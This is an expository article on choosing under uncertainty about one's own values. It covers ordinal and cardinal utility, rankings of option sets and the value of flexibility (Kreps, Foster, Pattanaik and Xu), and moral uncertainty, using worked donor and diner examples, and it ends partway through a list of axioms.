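# Choosing under uncertainty about one's own utility function: keeping options open and deferring to others

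## What it means to be unsure of one's own utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, should choose among courses of action. In the standard theory, the choice depends on what the agent believes about the world and how much it values each possible outcome. Most work on uncertainty concerns beliefs. For example, a farmer may not know whether it will rain but still know that a good harvest is better than a ruined one. A smaller literature in economics, moral philosophy and artificial intelligence research deals with agents who are unsure of their own values. Such an agent may know exactly what each action would bring about and still not know how good that would be.

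An *option* is anything the agent can choose, whether a single act or a whole plan. A *utility function* assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. How much the numbers mean varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the difference with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 900. A utility function read this way is *ordinal*, meaning that it represents the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore meaningless. A gamble with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which looks better than the 2.5 from even chances of 0 and 5. But if the top outcome is relabelled 10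 instead of 5, the second gamble averages 5 and looks better, even though the order of the four outcomes hasn't changed.

A *cardinal* utility function also represents how strong the preferences are. The usual way to measure this is to offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and to raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. This assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature, so 1, 4 and 5 describe the same traveller equally well, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

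A *menu* is a set of options from which the agent will choose one later. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, called it an opportunity set. Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak, and so may prefer a restaurant that serves both. She picks a menu when she picks the restaurant, and an option when she orders. The other dishes have value to her only because she is unsure of her utility function. If she knew it, a menu would be exactly as good as the best dish on it. She has two *candidate utility functions*, one that ranks salad higher and one that ranks steak higher, and either might turn out to be the one she should maximise.

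### Three sources of the uncertainty

The diner cannot foresee her own tastes, a problem economists took up early. Tjalling Koopmans wrote *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), and in a later paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* he described it as an attempt to express formally a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In discussion at the same meeting, he imagined a planner who sacrifices something now to "leave open more doors in the future". The planner builds machinery that can serve many kinds of production, although more specialised machinery would be cheaper for any one plan settled in advance. Koopmans admitted that his speculations had not gone far and that the idea was hard to formalise. Kreps later formalised it with a theorem on when choices among menus look like those of someone uncertain about future tastes.

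Time resolves this kind of uncertainty, as when evening comes and the diner is hungry for one thing or the other. Experience can also resolve it gradually. In papers of 1975 and 1979, Cyert and DeGroot treated a taste as an unknown quantity that the agent estimates from its experience. But *Value uncertainty*, a forum post that sorts the ways in which people can be unsure of what they value, points out that values shift through misinformation and changes in hormone levels as well as through better knowledge. An agent that waits will therefore learn what it wants at that later time, but not necessarily whether it should want it.

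Being unsure of one's own utility function is called evaluative uncertainty, or moral uncertainty when the values are moral ones. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all of this but does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and more facts about malaria would not tell her. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that most people are in Alice's position more often than they admit. Part of their evidence is that, in experiments, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about ethics, because moral judgements can't be scored against known answers, but it would be odd if people were better calibrated on ethics, which is the harder subject.

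Alice could resolve her uncertainty through reflection and argument. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model reflection as splitting a coarse option into finer ones. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that "divide the orange" covers several different divisions, and that one of them wants the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values before acting has strictly positive expected utility. One condition is that the agent does not expect reflection to shift its opinion of an option in any particular direction. Another is that it thinks reflection might reveal a difference it had missed. The result is about the average value of reflection, so Alice may still be undecided when she reaches the restaurant.

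Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Jane, a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally. She finds it plausible that animal welfare has moral value, but also that it has none. The risotto is morally better on the first view and no worse on the second, so it is hard to see how she could sensibly order the foie gras. If that is right, a moral view can give Jane a reason to choose the risotto even though she has not accepted that view.

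An agent may also be unsure of its utility function because the function belongs to someone else. Examples include a trustee who manages a child's money and a machine built to serve a person whose preferences its designers could not write down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares three options for such a machine: act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person. The same comparison appears in the off-switch game, a model of a machine that decides whether to let a person switch it off.

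The agent resolves this uncertainty with evidence about the person, which it gets by asking or by watching. Watching can be misleading, because people's behaviour doesn't always reflect their values. *Value uncertainty* points out that Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue doesn't show that he values losing, and that a student who leaves her revision to the last minute may not enjoy stress. To infer values from behaviour, an observer has to make assumptions about what the person believes, what they are able to do and how rationally they act. Under different assumptions, the same behaviour can fit quite different utility functions.

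Having conflicting values resembles being unsure of one's utility function, but it is a different condition. Dana, in the same post, cares about both maximising welfare and respecting rights absolutely, and the two conflict. She is sure that she holds both values. She can attach weights to them, but the weights would measure how important each value is, not how likely it is to be correct. Since she has no discovery to wait for, advice to keep her options open until she learns the answer is of little use to her.

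### Options as rows, candidates as columns

In his 1954 theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, Leonard Savage described a decision by its acts, the possible states of the world, and the outcome of each act in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows this as a table, with rows for a stroll with and without an umbrella, columns for rain and no rain, and an outcome in each cell, such as a miserable wet stroll. The same layout can represent uncertainty about one's own values if candidate utility functions replace the states of the world.

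A donor has one grant to give and is unsure whether nature or health matters more. The donor can pay for reserves (option *a*), clinics (*b*), or a programme that does some of each (*s*). The donor knows the relevant facts, such as how much land the reserves would protect and how many patients the clinics would treat. The two candidate utility functions are *u1*, on which nature matters more, and *u2*, on which health does.

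| Option | *u1* (nature) | *u2* (health) |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, reserves | 10 | 0 |
| *b*, clinics | 0 | 10 |
| *s*, mixed programme | 6 | 6 |

Decision rules for uncertainty about the world, such as the weather, can also be used for uncertainty about one's own values. The worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, scores each option by its lowest number, so *a* and *b* get 0 and *s* gets 6. With equal credence in the two candidate utility functions, the expected values are 5 for *a*, 5 for *b* and 6 for *s*. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, state the general form: a set of options, a finite set of possible valuations, a probability for each valuation, and a rule that combines each option's values into a single "meta-value".

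Both rules favour *s*, which the donor knows is not the best option under either candidate. Frank Jackson's medical case has the same structure. A doctor can prescribe one of three drugs for a skin complaint. The first is very likely to relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

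All this arithmetic compares numbers across a row, so it assumes that a 6 under *u1* is the same amount of value as a 6 under *u2*. The definition of a utility function doesn't guarantee this, because the zero and the unit of each column are arbitrary. Two travellers may have identical cardinal preferences over the three holidays even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Multiplying every number under *u2* by ten changes nothing about the preferences it represents, but with even credence the expected values become 5 for *a*, 50 for *b* and 33 for *s*, so clinics win. If we instead add 20 to every number under *u2*, expected value still picks *s*, but the lowest scores become 10 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 6 for *s*, so the worst-case rule picks reserves.

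The two rules therefore require different kinds of comparison between candidates. Expected value requires *unit comparability*, which means that the size of a gain under one candidate can be compared with the size of a gain under another. The worst-case rule requires *level comparability*, which means that we can say whether one option stands higher under one candidate than another option does under a different candidate. Both hold by stipulation in the donor's table, but in real cases someone has to argue for them. If the candidates only rank the options, there are no units to compare.

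Savage's framework carries over only in part. One of his axioms requires that learning the true state never changes the ranking of outcomes. Learning that it will rain, for example, makes a wet stroll more likely but does not change how pleasant it would be. But when the columns are candidate utility functions, learning the true column reverses the donor's ranking of reserves and clinics. Dietrich and Jabarian make the broader point that writing values into the states would undo the separation of beliefs from values on which such theories rest. The donor can still draw up the table and compute the sums, but Savage's proof that a rational agent maximises expected utility no longer applies, so anyone who averages across candidates has to defend the averaging on other grounds. Dietrich and Jabarian find a closer formal parallel in the "original position", a thought experiment about someone who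 does not know whose identity and values they will have. John Harsanyi argued for an expected-utility rule there and John Rawls for the worst-case rule, and their disagreement applies almost unchanged to the donor.

### Choosing before learning and after

Now suppose the donor must first choose a menu. The organisers of the mixed programme want a commitment today, which would leave the donor with the menu {*s*}. If the donor declines, reserves and clinics both remain available next year, giving the menu {*a*, *b*}. Which menu is better by the worst-case rule?

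In *choice after learning*, the donor finds out the right utility function before next year's decision. The menu {*a*, *b*} is then worth 10, because the donor can pick reserves if nature matters more and clinics if health matters more. In *choice before learning*, the donor will be just as unsure next year, and {*a*, *b*} is worth 0 because either pick might be the wrong one. (Tossing a coin between the two would give an expected score of 5 under each candidate utility function, still less than 6.) The menu {*s*} is worth 6 in both cases, so the ranking of the menus depends on whether the donor learns before choosing.

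For a menu *M*, the two worst-case values differ only in the order of the operations:

- after learning: the minimum over *u* of the maximum over *x* in *M* of *u*(*x*)
- before learning: the maximum over *x* in *M* of the minimum over *u* of *u*(*x*)

Any given menu is worth at least as much after learning as before, since an informed donor can always make the pick that an uninformed one would have made. Having all three options wouldn't hurt either, since {*a*, *b*, *s*} is worth 10 after learning and 6 before. The donor's difficulty is that keeping *a* and *b* open means giving up *s*.

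The reversal can also occur under expected value, not just under the worst-case rule. If the donor chooses after learning which candidate is correct, {*a*, *b*} has an expected value of 10 whatever the donor's credences are. If the donor chooses before learning, it is worth 5 at even credence and beats {*s*} only if the donor is more than 60% confident in one of the candidates. A donor who is fairly sure loses less by choosing early.

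The three sources of uncertainty tend to resolve at different times. People usually know their tastes by the time they have to choose, so the diner can count on knowing what she wants before she orders, which helps explain why the economics of menus developed around cases like hers. Moral uncertainty may remain when a decision is due. A government that does not know how to weigh future people against present ones still has to set its carbon tax, and will probably be no wiser when the next budget is due. For an agent that serves someone else, the timing depends on whether it can reach the person before it has to act, which is partly under its own control.

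The donor first lists the candidate utility functions and decides whether their numbers represent strengths of preference or only rankings, because that limits everything done with them afterwards. The donor then ranks the menus and, where the candidates disagree about the ranking, picks a rule for settling it. With that rule, the donor can work out the value of flexibility, meaning how good the mixed programme would have to be to justify giving up the other two. The last step is to decide whether to defer by letting another party make or veto the choice. It comes last because handing the grant to someone who already knows which column is right is another way of choosing after learning, and the donor needs the value of flexibility to judge what that is worth.

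## Comparing sets of options when only rankings are known

An agent that is sure of its ranking can value each menu by its best member. In *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022), Alice ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. She is indifferent among all menus that contain *x*, because she will pick *x* from any of them. She is also indifferent among the menus that contain *y* but not *x*.

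It follows that Alice never gains by merging two menus. The union of menus *A* and *B*, written *A* ∪ *B*, offers every option on either. If *A* is at least as good as *B*, then *A* ∪ *B* is exactly as good as *A*, because the best option on the merged menu was already on *A*.

All this assumes that Alice picks the option herself. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers two other cases. If nature picks at random, adding an option of below-average quality makes the menu worse. If a mortal enemy picks, adding options can make the menu worse but never better.

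In Kreps's example, a diner is unsure of her tastes. One restaurant serves only steak, another only chicken, and a third serves both. Unlike Alice, the diner can rank {steak} above {chicken} and still rank {steak, chicken} strictly above {steak}. This is reasonable because she expects to want steak but knows that she might want chicken when the evening comes.

### Kreps's two axioms

Which rankings of menus make sense for someone in the diner's position? Kreps assumed that there are finitely many options and that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus. He then imposed two axioms:

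1. If *A* contains *B*, then *A* is at least as good as *B*.
2. If *A* ∪ *B* is exactly as good as *A*, then for every menu *C*, *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C* is exactly as good as *A* ∪ *C*.

The first axiom, preference for flexibility, excludes both dieters who would rather not have cake within reach and people who dislike facing a menu of options they can't compare.

Under the second axiom, if adding *B* to *A* gains nothing, then adding *B* to any larger menu that contains *A* gains nothing either. This is because *B* can be useless to someone who has *A* only if, whatever they turn out to want, *A* holds something at least as good as anything in *B*. Any larger menu that contains *A* holds it too. Equivalently, an option that improves a large menu must also improve every smaller menu inside it. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), lists this version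 as a separate axiom called contraction consistency. Some well-known rules break it, including the worst-case rule.

### The ordinal theorem and its proof

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus satisfies both axioms exactly when the agent could have arrived at it in the following way. There is a finite list of *states*, each standing for one way the agent's tastes might turn out, and each state has its own utility function. For any menu, the agent finds the best score available in each state. It then combines those best scores into one number, using a function that rises whenever any of the scores rises, and ranks menus by that number. In symbols, *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when

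*W*(max *u*₁ on *A*, …, max *uₙ* on *A*) ≥ *W*(max *u*₁ on *B*, …, max *uₙ* on *B*)

where *u*₁ to *uₙ* are the utility functions of the *n* states and *W* is the combining function. The theorem is ordinal because *W* only has to be increasing. (Kreps also proved a version in which *W* is a plain sum.)

Anyone who judges menus this way satisfies the axioms, which is easy to check. The converse is hard to prove, because we must construct the states from a ranking of menus, with no tastes given.

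The proof begins with a relation between menus. *A* *dominates* *B* when *A* ∪ *B* is exactly as good as *A*, so someone who has *A* gains nothing from adding *B*. Domination is more demanding than being better. The diner prefers {steak} to {chicken}, but {steak} does not dominate {chicken}, because she would gain from having chicken as an option too.

The second axiom implies that a menu that dominates two others separately also dominates their union. Suppose *A* dominates both *B* and *C*, so *A* is as good as *A* ∪ *B* and as good as *A* ∪ *C*. The axiom allows *B* to be added to both sides of the second comparison, which makes *A* ∪ *B* as good as *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*. So *A* is as good as *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*, which means that it dominates *B* ∪ *C*. A similar argument from both axioms shows that if *A* dominates *B* and *B* dominates *C*, then *A* dominates *C*.

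Let *f*(*A*) be the set of all options that appear on any menu *A* dominates. Because *A* also dominates the union of these menus, *f*(*A*) is the largest set it dominates, so *A* dominates *B* exactly when *B* lies inside *f*(*A*). Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique study *f* as a closure operator, which means that *f*(*A*) always contains *A*, adding options to *A* never removes any from *f*(*A*), and applying *f* a second time changes nothing.

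There is one state for each distinct largest set *K* that *f* assigns to some menu. In that state, the utility function gives 0 to options inside *K* and 1 to options outside it, so a menu's best score is 0 if the whole menu lies inside *K* and 1 otherwise.

With these states, *A* dominates *B* exactly when *A* scores at least as high as *B* in every state. If *A* dominates *B*, then *B* scores 0 in every state where *A* does. In such a state *A* lies inside *K*, so *f*(*A*) does too, and so does *B*. If *A* does not dominate *B*, then in the state built from *f*(*A*), *A* scores 0 but *B* scores 1, because *B* has at least one option outside *f*(*A*).

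The last step is to show that the agent's ranking rises with the scores. If *A* scores at least as high as *B* in every state and higher in at least one, then *A* dominates *B* and *B* does not dominate *A*. So *A* is as good as *A* ∪ *B*, which is strictly better than *B*. If *A* and *B* have the same score in every state, each dominates the other and they are equally good. Numbering the menus from worst to best therefore gives the kind of combining function the theorem requires.

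Here is the construction at work on three options. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique contrast Alice with Bob, who may turn out to rank *x* above *y* above *z*, or *y* above *x* above *z*. Let *x* be steak, *y* chicken and *z* soup. Suppose Bob puts the menus with both steak and chicken first, then those with steak but no chicken, then those with chicken but no steak, and soup alone last. Soup never adds anything to a menu that has steak or chicken on it, so the largest dominated sets are:

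- *f*({soup}) = {soup}
- *f*({steak}) = {steak, soup}
- *f*({chicken}) = {chicken, soup}
- *f*({steak, chicken}) = {steak, chicken, soup}

In the state built from the last set every menu scores 0, so it can be dropped. The other three give these best scores:

| Menu | State from {soup} | State from {steak, soup} | State from {chicken, soup} |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chicken, with or without soup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
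| steak, with or without soup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| steak and chicken, with or without soup | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A combining function that assigns 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the table's four rows, from top to bottom, reproduces Bob's ranking. It never ranks a menu lower for having a higher score. Steak and chicken each score higher in one state, so the scores alone don't determine which menu ranks higher, and only the combining function represents Bob's preference for {steak} over {chicken}.

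### Why the theorem is only "as if"

Bob had two possible rankings, and the construction produced three states. In the first he is happy with either steak or chicken, in the second he wants only chicken, and in the third only steak. The first state isn't needed, because the other two columns alone determine which menus dominate which. In the state where he wants only chicken, steak is no better than soup, although Bob prefers steak to soup under both of his original rankings. So at least three different sets of tastes fit all of Bob's choices between menus, and they differ even on whether he might ever be indifferent between steak and soup.

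The same holds in general. Barberà and colleagues report Nehring and Puppe's result that if a ranking of menus satisfies flexibility and contraction consistency, then some set of underlying rankings exists, but it may not be unique. Kreps accordingly claimed only that the agent behaves *as if* its tastes were uncertain.

An agent may keep options open because it is unsure which ones will remain available, rather than because it is unsure of its tastes. As Barberà and colleagues point out, a diner who is certain that she prefers steak may still want chicken on the menu in case the steak runs out. They prove that if an agent never ranks two menus as equal and always prefers a menu to any smaller menu it contains, then uncertainty about which options will survive can fully explain its ranking. Uncertainty about tastes can also explain any such ranking, so an observer who sees only the diner's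 choice of restaurant can't tell which explanation is correct.

This matters a great deal for anyone trying to infer a person's utility function from how much flexibility the person chooses to keep. It matters less to an agent that is unsure of its own utility function but already has a list of candidates, because that agent needs to use the candidates to rank menus.

### Ranking menus from the candidates

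Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom*, written in 1993 and issued in 2010, ranks sets of options by their *effective freedom*. *A* has at least as much effective freedom as *B* if, for every candidate ranking, *A* contains an option at least as good as everything in *B*. *A* has strictly more if, in addition, *A*'s best option is strictly better than *B*'s under at least one candidate. The option in *A* that meets this standard can differ from one candidate to the next, so Foster assumes that people choose after learning which ranking is theirs.

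This is the same as Kreps's domination relation, but Foster derives it directly from the candidates, whereas Kreps derived it from a ranking of menus. Foster defines a menu's *effective opportunity set* as all the options for which, under each candidate, the menu contains something at least as good. This set corresponds to Kreps's *f*(*A*), and *A* has at least as much effective freedom as *B* exactly when *A*'s effective opportunity set contains *B*'s. Kreps went on to rank every pair of menus with a combining function, while Foster stops at domination.

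Rankings alone are sometimes enough to show that one set of options dominates another. Suppose a donor will learn whether nature or health matters more. Keeping both reserves and clinics as options is better than committing to the mixed programme, because each candidate utility function ranks either reserves or clinics above the mixed programme.

The candidates needn't agree about any pair of options for this to work. Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films, who is choosing among four films, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. On some nights she wants dancing and would rather avoid fights, and ranks the films in that order. On other nights she wants fights and her ranking is reversed, so the two rankings disagree about every pair of films. Even so, {*w*, *z*} beats {*x*, *y*}, because it contains her favourite film for either mood.

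But many pairs of menus remain unranked. The menu {*w*, *y*} is better than {*x*, *z*} on a dancing night, when Kamala would pick *w*, and worse on a fighting night, when she would pick *z*, so her preferences over these menus are incomplete. Being unranked is different from being equally good. Foster shows that merging two unranked menus always gives a menu strictly better than either, whereas merging two menus that Alice thinks equally good gains her nothing.

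How many pairs of menus go unranked depends on how much the candidate rankings agree. Foster adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen, with three good options, labelled great, terrific and wonderful, and three bad ones, labelled bad, awful and dismal. Every candidate ranking places each good option above each bad one, and the rankings are otherwise unrestricted. Then any menu with at least one good option beats any menu with none, even if the second menu is longer. If both menus have good options, the bad ones make no difference, and one menu has at least as much effective freedom as the other only if it includes all of the other's good options.

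If the agent must choose before learning, the argument for Foster's ranking fails, because the agent can no longer match its pick to the right candidate. Sen proposed a stricter test for this case, in which *A* ranks at least as high as *B* only if some single option in *A* is at least as good as everything in *B* under every candidate. An agent that knows only the rankings can compare few sets this way. Kamala cannot rank {*w*, *z*} against {*x*, *y*}. She cannot even rank {*w*, *z*} as equal to itself, since neither film is at least as good as the other on both kinds of night. Similarly, the donor cannot rank the mixed programme alone against the menu of reserves and clinics.

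The economist Kenneth Arrow thought incompleteness a serious fault. He argued that if the idea of freedom is to have operational meaning, "it must lead to a complete ordering", and he used probabilities and utilities to get one. An agent does have to pick a menu in the end, but it can still use an incomplete ranking to decide which menus to discard. Foster also notes in its favour that, if the candidates' utility numbers are fixed, *A* has at least as much effective freedom as *B* exactly when *A*'s expected value is at least as high as *B*'s under every assignment of probabilities to the candidates. An agent that goes beyond Foster's ranking is therefore relying on something that the candidates' rankings alone don't contain.

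### Counting options

If the agent has only one candidate ranking, effective freedom reduces to Alice's rule, which values a menu by its best member. If every possible ranking of the options is a candidate, then for any option in *B* that is missing from *A*, some candidate ranks that option first, and *A* fails the test. So *A* has at least as much effective freedom as *B* only if *A* contains all of *B*. This is the *inclusion order*, which does not rank two menus when each has an option the other lacks.

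Foster also proposes completing his ranking by counting the options in each menu's effective opportunity set and ranking menus by the count. This agrees with effective freedom wherever effective freedom ranks two menus. With only one candidate ranking, it is still the best-member rule. If every ranking is a candidate, each menu's effective opportunity set is the menu itself, so the rule ranks menus by how many options they contain.

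Economists had already reached the plain count by another route. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to measure freedom of choice for its own sake, apart from what the agent gets out of it. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
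- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, leaves their order unchanged.

Together these axioms force the agent to rank menus by the number of options. Suppose there are three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first axiom makes {*a*} and {*b*} equal, so {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} are equal by the third. The same step shows that all the two-option menus are equal, and the second axiom ranks them above the single-option menus. Adding *c* to both {*a*, *b*} and {*a*} then ranks the full menu above {*a*, *c*}, and so above every two-option menu. Pattanaik and Xu called this rule naive, and their theorem is perhaps best read as showing how strong the axioms are.

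Foster tested which axiom is responsible by weakening the second and third. If the second requires only that adding a second option never reduces freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If the third axiom is also limited to adding options, not removing them, the possible rankings are by number of options up to some ceiling, so that, for example, a fourth option and any after it add nothing. All of these rankings still ignore what the options are, so the axiom responsible is the first, under which any two single-option menus are equally good.

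That axiom is reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about its own tastes. Suppose there are three options, all six strict rankings are equally likely, and an option scores 3 if it comes first, 2 if second and 1 if last. The best option then scores an average of 2 on a one-option menu, 8/3 on a two-option menu and 3 on the full menu, so the average depends only on how many options the menu has. Foster shows that this holds for any number of options if an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, although that choice of utility function is an extra assumption.

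A more recent argument for counting options doesn't use probabilities. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) looked for the complete ranking closest to a given incomplete one. They measure the distance between two rankings by how much the resulting choices differ. For every collection of items that might be on offer, they count the items that are unbeaten under one ranking but not the other, then add up the counts. They prove that when the items are menus and the incomplete ranking is the inclusion order, the one closest complete ranking is the ranking of menus by their number of options.

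A case with two options shows why. Inclusion leaves {*x*} and {*y*} unranked and counting makes them equal, so under both rankings an agent could take either when {*x*, *y*} isn't on offer. The two rankings lead to the same choices from every collection of menus, so the distance between them is 0. A ranking that put {*x*} above {*y*} would rule out {*y*} in two collections, the one with just those two menus and the one that also includes the empty menu, so its distance from inclusion is 2. With three options, counting no longer matches inclusion perfectly, because it puts {*y*, *z*} above {*x*} while inclusion leaves them unranked, but every other complete ranking is farther from inclusion.

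Nishimura and Ok rightly say that this is no argument for counting options in practice. The result applies only when flexibility is all that matters about a menu, so it doesn't apply once the agent has reasons to tell the options apart. It also depends on the measure of distance. The standard alternative, named after Kemeny, Snell and Bogart, counts the pairwise comparisons on which two rankings differ. On that measure, a tie adds two comparisons to an unranked pair, one in each direction, whereas a strict preference adds only one. All completions without ties are therefore equally close to the inclusion order, and counting isn't among the closest.

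Sen made the best-known objection to counting. Suppose he wants to go home from the office, and compare being allowed only to hop there on one leg with being allowed only to walk normally. Counting ranks these menus equally because each has one option. Sen finds this absurd, since he would much rather walk. He also gains little freedom if he is already allowed to walk and is then allowed to hop as well. Defenders of the first axiom can answer that neither one-option menu offers any *choice*, which seems fair as a claim about choice alone. But an agent that wants to do well by its utility function, whichever it is, should care about the difference between walking and hopping if all its candidate functions put walking first.

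Jones and Sugden turned this conflict into an impossibility result, which Barberà and colleagues prove in three lines. An option is *significant* on a menu if at least one ranking that a reasonable person might have puts it strictly above everything else there. It seems natural to require that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. The third requirement is that all single-option menus offer equal freedom. These requirements conflict if every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing, so {walk, hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. But {walk} and {hop} offer equal freedom, so {walk, hop} would have to offer more freedom than itself. One of the three requirements must therefore be dropped. For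 an agent with candidate utility functions, it should be the equality of single-option menus, because the other two follow from effective freedom if the candidates are the reasonable rankings.

Counting also depends on how the agent divides up its options. Ten nearly identical steaks count as ten options, but may offer less variety than one steak and one chicken dish. Counting doesn't work if the options form a continuum, such as the ways a shopper could divide a budget, because there are infinitely many of them. Pattanaik and Xu later measured a menu's volume instead in such cases.

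Foster's completion avoids Sen's objection because it counts the options a menu can match instead of the options on it. If every candidate ranking puts walking above hopping, {walk} matches both and scores 2, while {hop} matches only hopping and scores 1. But the scores still depend on how the options are listed. Of Kamala's four films, {*w*, *y*} can match *w*, *x* and *y*, and {*x*, *z*} can match *x*, *y* and *z*, so the two menus tie at three. Suppose a fifth film comes out that falls between *w* and *x* in both of her rankings. {*w*, *y*} can match it, since *w* is better on a dancing night and *y* on a fighting night. {*x*, *z*} can't, because the new film is better than both on a dancing night. {*w*, *y*} therefore wins four to three, even though neither menu includes the new film.

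## Comparing sets of options when strengths of preference are known

Foster's ranking leaves many pairs of menus unranked because it uses only the order of the options under each candidate. An agent can rank every pair if it has a probability for each candidate utility function and the candidates' units are comparable. In choice after learning, a menu's expected value is the probability-weighted sum of the best utility it offers under each candidate:

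*V*(*M*) = *p*₁ × (max *u*₁ on *M*) + … + *pₙ* × (max *uₙ* on *M*)

This is Kreps's representation with a weighted sum as the combining function. Suppose the donor has credence 0.6 that nature matters more and 0.4 that health does. As before, reserves (*a*) score 10 under *u1* and 0 under *u2*, clinics (*b*) score 0 and 10, and the mixed programme (*s*) scores 6 under both. The menu {*a*, *s*} is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, because the donor would fund reserves if nature turns out to matter more and the mixed programme otherwise.

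| Menu | Choice after learning | Choice before learning |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 6 | 6 |
| {*b*} | 4 | 4 |
| {*s*} | 6 | 6 |
| {*a*, *s*} | 8.4 | 6 |
| {*b*, *s*} | 7.6 | 6 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 10 | 6 |
| {*a*, *b*, *s*} | 10 | 6 |

The formula puts {*a*, *s*} above {*b*, *s*}, a pair that Foster's ranking leaves open because each menu is better under one candidate.

### Why uncertainty alone gives no reason for flexibility

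In the right-hand column of the table, no menu is worth more than its best single option. This holds for any expected-value agent that will learn nothing before it chooses. Such an agent will pick the option with the highest expected utility, so a menu *M* is worth

the maximum over *x* in *M* of *p*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *pₙuₙ*(*x*)

The sum assigns each option *x* a number, *ū*(*x*), that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. So *ū* is itself a utility function, and the agent values each menu by its best member under *ū*, just as Alice does with her single ranking. Nobody who watched the donor's choices could tell the donor apart from someone who is certain that reserves are worth 6, clinics 4 and the mixed programme 6. The same is true for gambles, because the expected value of *ū* over a gamble's outcomes equals the gamble's expected utility averaged over the candidates.

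So an expected-value agent gains from flexibility only if it expects to learn something. Even then, learning adds nothing to a menu's value if the same option is best under every candidate utility function with positive probability.

The averaging argument also covers partial learning. Suppose the donor is waiting for a philosopher's advice, which is equally likely to raise the donor's credence in nature from 0.6 to 0.9 or to lower it to 0.3. In the first case the donor will value reserves, clinics and the mixed programme at 9, 1 and 6, and in the second at 3, 7 and 6. Today the donor therefore ranks menus exactly like someone who is equally likely to have either of those two utility functions and will learn which before choosing. The menu {*a*, *b*} is worth 8, the average of 9 and 7. The value of flexibility depends on how much the agent's possible valuations at the time of choice differ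 from each other, and they can differ much less than the original candidate utility functions do.

### What menus of lotteries add

Several sets of tastes can explain the same choices among menus, and replacing rankings with numbers doesn't fix this by itself. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, describe an agent who has three options and always prefers the longer of two menus. If the agent adds up the best score a menu offers under each taste, either of these two lists of tastes produces that ranking:

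| Option | List 1, taste 1 | List 1, taste 2 | List 1, taste 3 | List 2, taste 1 | List 2, taste 2 | List 2, taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *y* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *z* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A menu of one option is worth 4 on List 1 and 3 on List 2. On both lists, a menu of two options is worth 5 and a menu of three is worth 6. The lists have no taste in common, since every taste on List 1 gives two of the options equal utility and no taste on List 2 does.

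Dekel and colleagues tell the lists apart by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a coin toss between *x* and *y* is added to a menu that contains *x* and a coin toss between *y* and *z*. On List 1 the new lottery is never better than the best item already there, so the menu's value stays at 5. On List 2 an agent with taste 2 would get 1 from either of the original items and 1.5 from the new one, which raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. An observer can therefore rule out one of the lists by asking whether the agent would give up anything to have the extra lottery.

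The theorem for agents who never mind having more options uses five axioms:

- The ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so a small enough change to a menu's lotteries doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- At least one menu is strictly better than another.
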